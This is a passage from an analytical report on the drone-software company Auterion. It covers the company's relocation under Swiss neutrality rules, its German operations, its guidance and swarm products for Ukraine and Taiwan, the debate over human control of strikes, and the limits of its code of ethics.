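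Auterion probably had two centres for several years. Two months before the move, Auterion (2024) introduced its first chief financial officer in a release datelined both Moorpark and Zurich. Most likely, the company began in Switzerland, came to treat its California office as the corporate headquarters at some point, and then moved that office to Arlington. Swissinfo would then be describing the whole move from Switzerland to Arlington, and the company only the move from California. The register copy is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. It shows that Auterion AG is still active in Zurich and includes membership of a group of companies in its stated purpose, but it doesn't name the parent company or say when the group took its present form.

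### What Swiss law forbids

Auterion didn't mention Swiss law in its announcement, though it has elsewhere cited a better regulatory environment in the United States. The Hague Convention on neutrality has required Switzerland since 1910 to treat all sides in a war equally. Switzerland therefore bans arms exports to countries at war, as Swissinfo explains. A Swiss company could not ship weapons to Ukraine in 2024, even though Russia was the attacker. That August, a committee of the upper house of parliament also rejected a proposal to supply Ukraine with helmets and flak jackets for civilians, because it considered the proposal incompatible with neutrality.

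Controls also apply to dual-use goods, such as drones, which have both civilian and military uses. Software is much harder to control than a drone, which customs officers can see. Andrew Reddie, who runs a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, told Swissinfo that a technology can spread once it exists. A company can develop a program for civilian use in Switzerland and have engineers in another country adapt it for the military. PX4's code is on the internet, so engineers abroad can get it without any company exporting it.

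The Swiss economics ministry confirmed to Swissinfo that these rules still cover whatever a company develops in Switzerland, even if it moves its headquarters abroad. Auterion's engineers in Zurich therefore could not design weapons for Ukraine, even though the company had an office in Arlington. To do that work, Auterion needed to put its military engineering in another country. It says that its Zurich staff work only on civilian business.

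Outsiders can't easily check that division. AuterionOS runs on both civilian and military drones, and an improvement that keeps a mapping drone steady in the wind would be just as useful on an attack drone. ETH Zurich, where the technology began, says it has no influence over the company's decisions.

Auterion put its head office near Washington to be close to its customers. Swiss law meant its weapons work had to be done outside Switzerland, but that work could have gone to many other countries. The restrictions affected other Swiss drone companies too. Nathanael Apter of the drone industry association said in July 2024 that young German and French manufacturers were benefiting from Ukrainian orders that neutrality rules kept Swiss companies from taking. Parliament's attempt to loosen the War Materiel Act and the referendum campaign against it came in 2025 and 2026, too late to affect Auterion's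 move.

### Why some reports call it German-American

Much of the European work that can't happen in Zurich now happens in Munich. Germany belongs to NATO and buys far more arms than Switzerland does. The founder of Avientus, another Swiss drone start-up, similarly says in the University of St.Gallen's *From apps to drones* that Swiss export rules and the lack of NATO membership hold the company back, and that Munich looks attractive as a second location because it has plenty of capital for defence.

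Auterion registered its Munich company in January 2021, according to the register entry *Auterion GmbH*. The company stayed small until 2024. Auterion's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024* (2025) shows that its balance sheet grew that year from €1.4 million to €7.3 million, and its debt to its shareholders rose from €1.25 million to €5.2 million. Its shareholders were therefore paying for an expansion in Germany while Auterion moved its head office to Arlington, Virginia. The Munich company also lobbies the German government and parliament on arms and defence policy, and spent between €70,000 and €80,000 on this in 2025, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

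In 2026 Auterion began producing drones near Munich with a Ukrainian partner to fill a German government order. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), a report on this by the aviation site aero.de, calls the company German-American. So does hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026), which covers a second production venture in Germany. Lunden says Auterion has joint headquarters in Munich and Arlington, but the company lists Arlington as its headquarters and Munich as its EU base.

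Even a single reporter, writing for the defence publisher Janes, has used two labels for Auterion's nationality. Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*, called the company "US-German" in April. Three months later, Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, called it "Swiss-US". "German-American" fairly describes where Auterion now finds its military customers and builds its drones, but it leaves out Zurich, where the company began and still does its civilian development.

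## How did Meier's company come to supply weapons technology, and how does he defend it?

When Auterion raised its first money in 2018, defence was not on its immediate roadmap, according to Lunden, and the company had what Swissinfo calls a non-weapons policy. Swissinfo does not give the policy's wording or say when it ended. The policy presumably allowed sales to armies, since Auterion was working on the Pentagon's small reconnaissance drones from 2020. Holybro, a manufacturer of Pixhawk boards, has a stricter *Code of Conduct* that excludes sales for weapons, for systems that locate targets and for military drones of any kind. That rule would have excluded the Pentagon work too.

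According to Resilience Media's *Auterion Raises €130M, Unveils Long-Range Strike Drone* (2025), Auterion turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed gaps in NATO's capabilities. Some of the company's technology went to the front in reconnaissance aircraft. A Reuters photograph from June 2024 shows a Ukrainian soldier in the Kharkiv region launching a drone that was made by the German company Quantum Systems and contains important Auterion components.

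### From Skynode S to swarms

That same month, Auterion announced Skynode S, a small computer that manufacturers can build into attack drones. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video and usually flies into the target. If jamming cuts the radio link, the pilot loses control. Skynode S uses the drone's camera, without radio or GPS, to keep the drone on course towards a target the operator has already chosen. Meier had put a computer on his student drone for a similar reason.

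In its press release, Auterion (2024) called the software proven in combat in Ukraine and compared its price to a smartphone's. The company described several months of development, hundreds of test flights and successful attacks by Ukrainian customers, so they were using the product before Auterion announced it. Auterion also called Skynode S the first product of its kind to offer swarm control. That claim was premature, at least for FPV drones. Two years later, Breaking Defense's *Auterion, Ukrainian drone-maker Skyfall to supply 50,000 FPVs* (2026) reported that these drones would get swarming in a future software update.

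The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, selected Auterion twice in this period, for development work rather than mass orders. In August 2024 it chose Auterion and two other companies to work on controlling small drones under heavy radio interference. In March 2025 it chose Auterion as one of four companies for Artemis, a programme to build prototypes of long-range, one-way attack drones. That October, Auterion announced that it had completed the programme with tests in Ukraine.

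The first mass order came in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to pay $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine. Each kit adds Skynode to a drone that a pilot would otherwise fly by hand. Meier said Auterion had already shipped thousands and the new contract increased its support more than tenfold, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion to deliver 33,000 AI drone strike kits to Ukraine*. The price is about $1,500 per kit, which fits the comparison with a smartphone, though a fairly expensive one.

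Auterion was also selling to Taiwan. In June 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding on swarming software with the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's state weapons developer. Thunder Tiger, a Taiwanese drone maker, agreed to buy software licences for around 25,000 drones. By September, Resilience Media had reported a multi-year deal to supply the Taiwanese military.

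Auterion unveiled Nemyx, its swarm software, on 3 September 2025. It lets one operator direct several drones from different manufacturers as a group. The launch video showed a swarm attacking two tanks at once, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion unveils Nemyx, a swarm engine enabling coordinated drone strikes across platforms*. The largest swarm Auterion had demonstrated by January 2026 had about 20 drones. Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* reports that Meier told Janes the software could handle hundreds, but he was describing what it was designed to do.

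It is unclear how much swarming has happened in the war. Meier said in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were already using the Nemyx software on the battlefield. This is hard to reconcile with the promise ten months later that swarming would come in a future update. He may have meant other drones, or only part of the software.

### What 2026 brought

Until 2026, Auterion mainly supplied software and electronics for other companies' drones. That year, it became a co-owner of drone production through a joint venture with Airlogix, a Ukrainian manufacturer. The companies agreed to form the venture in February, in the presence of President Volodymyr Zelensky and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius. *Ukraine’s drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) shows them with Meier at the signing. The venture won a German government contract in April, and its production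 line could later supply the German armed forces too, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion Airlogix Joint Venture secures German contract*.

An order for 50,000 Shrikes, FPV drones made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall and fitted with Skynode S, followed in July. In *Germany funds 50,000 strike drones for Ukraine, source says*, Bryan-Low (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that Germany is paying. SkyFall confirmed that Germany was involved. In November, Auterion and SkyFall agreed to form their own joint venture to mass-produce drones at a new German factory, according to Singsit (2026) in *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*.

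Auterion also moved into defence against drones. *Talon* (Σταύρου, 2026) describes an interceptor of that name that stops an incoming drone by hitting it and carries no explosive warhead. In early October, Auterion presented a launch system, also called Nemyx, that stores drones from several manufacturers, keeps them charged and updated, and can launch them one at a time or as a swarm. It can stay in place for months without a crew. According to *Auterion Nemyx* (CPM Defence Network, 2026), the system was available to the first integration partners, so it was still at an early stage.

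### Ordered, delivered and used

The three large orders for Ukraine had reached different stages by the autumn of 2026.

| Order | Value | Delivery | What is known about combat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 guidance kits | $50 million | Complete by July 2026, according to Meier | Ukrainian forces used earlier versions |
| 50,000 Shrike drones with Skynode S | About €90 million | Began in July 2026, remainder due that year | SkyFall lists hits by the Shrike, without separating those guided by Auterion's software |
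| More than 5,000 long-range drones from the Airlogix venture | About €300 million | First drones built by September 2026, completion due by mid-2027 | Airlogix calls its aircraft combat-proven |

Nearly all the delivery figures come from Auterion. The German and Ukrainian defence ministries declined to comment to Bryan-Low on the Shrike order. Meier told her that Auterion was helping to supply 100,000 drones to Ukraine in 2026, including the 33,000 Pentagon kits. But a year earlier he had said those kits would reach Ukraine by the end of 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost*. Either they arrived late or the 2026 total includes some delivered in 2025. The three orders add up to only about 88,000, and part of the Airlogix order will not be ready until 2027, so other contracts must make up the difference.

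Accounts differ on what the Pentagon kits were for. Auterion calls them strike kits, while RBC-Ukraine and UNITED24 Media describe them as mainly for interceptors that protect against Russia's long-range Shahed drones. UNITED24 Media estimates that 33,000 kits could bring down 23,000 to 26,000 Shaheds, assuming that every kit goes on an interceptor and 70 to 80% succeed.

SkyFall's list of hits is longer and includes a Russian Mi-8 helicopter, armoured vehicles and artillery. But Ukrainian forces have flown the Shrike since 2023, before Auterion announced Skynode S, so the list is better evidence for the drone than for the guidance. According to DroneXL (2026), the Pentagon had soldiers score drones from 26 manufacturers in live strike missions in February 2026, and Auterion was among the eleven companies that won orders. A version of the Shrike ranked first. These results add a little evidence,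 since they show that American soldiers rated drones from Auterion and SkyFall highly, but they don't isolate the software's contribution.

That contribution matters because of the drone's price. In *50,000 Drones. A new Era for Auterion and the whole Western industry*, Meier puts the cost of a Shrike with Auterion's software at about $2,050, and the cheapest hand-flown Ukrainian models cost around $400, both without a warhead. Meier argues that a cheap drone that misses is wasted money. On price alone, though, the guided drone has to hit about five times as often to match the cheap drone's cost per hit. If 10% of the cheap drones hit, each hit costs $4,000, and Auterion's drones would need a 51% hit rate to match that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Auterion, because its price includes ground stations and overheads, and a missed attack also takes up a pilot's time and perhaps puts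 the pilot at risk. Still, Meier's post gives no hit rate, which readers would need to judge his argument.

### Meier's case for the work

Meier argues that democracies must be able to defend themselves, and he told Swissinfo that supplying them was "a moral obligation". In the interview *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy* (Biggs, 2026), he called warfare and defence the most important problem the company could work on. He has also stopped using the cautious language of a dual-use company. "We see ourselves as a war tech company," he said at a conference in September 2025.

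Meier also defends his work on military grounds, telling Lunden that "autonomous mass", meaning large numbers of drones coordinated by software, would decide battles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues along similar lines. According to CSIS, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and in October 2025 Russia fired about 24 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities for every missile. CSIS also calls the constant link to a human operator the shared weakness of today's drones.

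The figures support the claim about numbers better than the claim about software. If most drones still depend on that link, then people flew most of the drones behind the 80% by hand. Ukraine also makes millions of drones a year, so Auterion's 100,000 would be at most about 5% of the supply. Meier may be right about where the war is heading, but so far Ukraine has relied mostly on cheap drones without his software.

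From this he concludes that the West must achieve "supremacy in autonomy first", now in Ukraine, next in Taiwan and later in commercial industry. He wants dozens of manufacturers in allied countries, rather than one giant company, to build the drones and share a common software layer, which he calls federating. At an event with the arms maker Rheinmetall, he compared the lack of such a layer to NATO having to fight without a common language, Resilience Media reports.

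Auterion sells that common layer. In an essay of 1 July 2026, Meier argued that governments now buy drones the way people buy mobile phones, replacing the hardware every two or three years, and that the lasting value is in the software. DroneXL checked his three examples, from the United States, Germany and Ukraine, and found them broadly accurate. But Meier did not mention that Auterion won an order in the American competition, that one of Germany's three suppliers owns part of Auterion, or that Auterion has a joint venture building drones for Ukraine.

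DroneXL's more serious objection is that armies that escape dependence on one drone maker could become dependent on one operating system, much as computer buyers did with Windows. Meier himself likes the Windows comparison. The site would rather have governments own the interface and let every supplier, including Auterion, compete to implement it. Meier gave away PX4 and MAVLink, which partly answers this concern, but an army using Nemyx would depend on a commercial product as well as the free software underneath.

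### Who decides to strike?

In the July 2026 post, Meier writes that a human designates every target and that this decision is "never delegated to a machine". He calls this a choice, not a technical limitation. CPM Defence Network reports the same rule for the launch system, in which a person assigns the target and the software handles what follows.

The product exists to complete an attack after the radio link fails, which can include the whole final approach. A pilot with a working link can still turn the drone away if civilians come close or the people under attack surrender, but an operator who has lost the link can't. Meier could reply that a jammed drone without guidance is out of anyone's control and may come down anywhere, but the post does not discuss the problem.

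Swarms put more strain on the rule. Rozouvan describes a military exercise in late 2025 in which one operator marked four vehicles and the drones then attacked them independently. One person can look carefully at four vehicles, but Meier expects swarms of hundreds. In an Auterion release about another demonstration, he is quoted as saying that modern attacks are "simply too fast for manual coordination". If attacks are too fast for people to coordinate, a human may still approve every strike but could have only a moment to check each target.

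The rule also depends on Auterion and its customers following it, because Meier himself says the technology could be used otherwise. Other researchers want the state to set the limit. In January 2023, the drone researcher Davide Scaramuzza and many colleagues asked the Swiss government to ensure that algorithms never decide on life or death, according to the University of Zurich. Meier's rule is compatible with that demand, but a company can change its own rule without outside approval.

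He says little about other risks of autonomous weapons. The July post does not mention mistaken targets, or enemies capturing and copying the guidance computers. The danger he described to Biggs was hostile drones near places such as airports and stadiums, and he expected defences like Auterion's to reduce it within a few years.

### The slogan, the spread and the university

Romeo Durscher, the former Auterion manager who said investors wanted a bigger market than public safety, also dismisses the company's moral language. He told Swissinfo in 2024 that five years earlier the company had described its technology as "for peaceful purposes", and that it now spoke of protecting democracy. He called this "a feel-good statement" with little behind it.

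Auterion says customers asked for the products as democracies looked for ways to defend themselves. That doesn't contradict Durscher, since a company can respond to customers, please its investors and believe in the cause at the same time. Durscher left in 2023, before the launch of Skynode S, so he is a better witness to the commercial pressure than to the final decision. The change of slogan shows that the company gave up its earlier principle when circumstances changed, and Meier would say that what changed was the outbreak of a war in Europe.

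Berkeley researcher Andrew Reddie, who warned that technology can spread once it exists, sees a danger in governments funding basic technology that others later turn into weapons. Swissinfo also raised the possibility that authoritarian states and terrorist groups could get hold of it. Chips from u-blox, another ETH spin-off, have already turned up in Russian Orlan-10 drones in Ukraine. Auterion has a harder problem than a chip maker in one respect, because it sends tens of thousands of its computers to a front line where the enemy can pick up the ones that fail.

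ETH Zurich says that it has no influence over Auterion and that it does research for the civilian sector. Vanessa Wood, its vice president for technology transfer, said the university checks in advance whether results could have military uses and fall under export controls. But the Swiss economics ministry told Swissinfo that it is up to ETH to decide how far a spin-off has obligations beyond export controls and sanctions. Innosuisse, the national innovation agency, said the companies are responsible. These answers may all be legally correct, but they leave nobody outside Auterion to decide whether it should sell a particular weapon.

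### Can a code of ethics limit free software?

Auterion's *Code of ethics*, which the company revised to reflect its new role, excludes work with governments that are not democratically elected or do not allow a free press. It also excludes technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But the code also gives Auterion a reason to supply weapons, because in it the company promises not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions. Auterion cited this promise when it launched Skynode S.

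The limit is vague because the code names no countries and no outside body to judge whether a press is free. Meier refused to tell Swissinfo which countries qualify besides Ukraine and the United States. The code also leaves open what happens if an elected government with a free press wants to use the products in an unlawful war. The promise to supply democracies would then conflict with the clause on international law.

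Auterion can still enforce the code for what it sells. A government that it rejects gets no Skynode computers, Nemyx licence, updates or engineering support. This is a real restriction because the guidance and swarm software are commercial products that a buyer can't download with PX4.

Auterion's code of ethics cannot control who uses PX4, because the software's permissive licence allows even the armies that Auterion refuses to supply to use it. Meier chairs the Dronecode Foundation, according to CEPA, but neither he nor the foundation can take back software that people have already copied under that licence. Auterion also promises in its code of ethics to contribute its improvements to open-source projects. Any improvements to PX4 that it publishes are immediately available to governments without elections or a free press.
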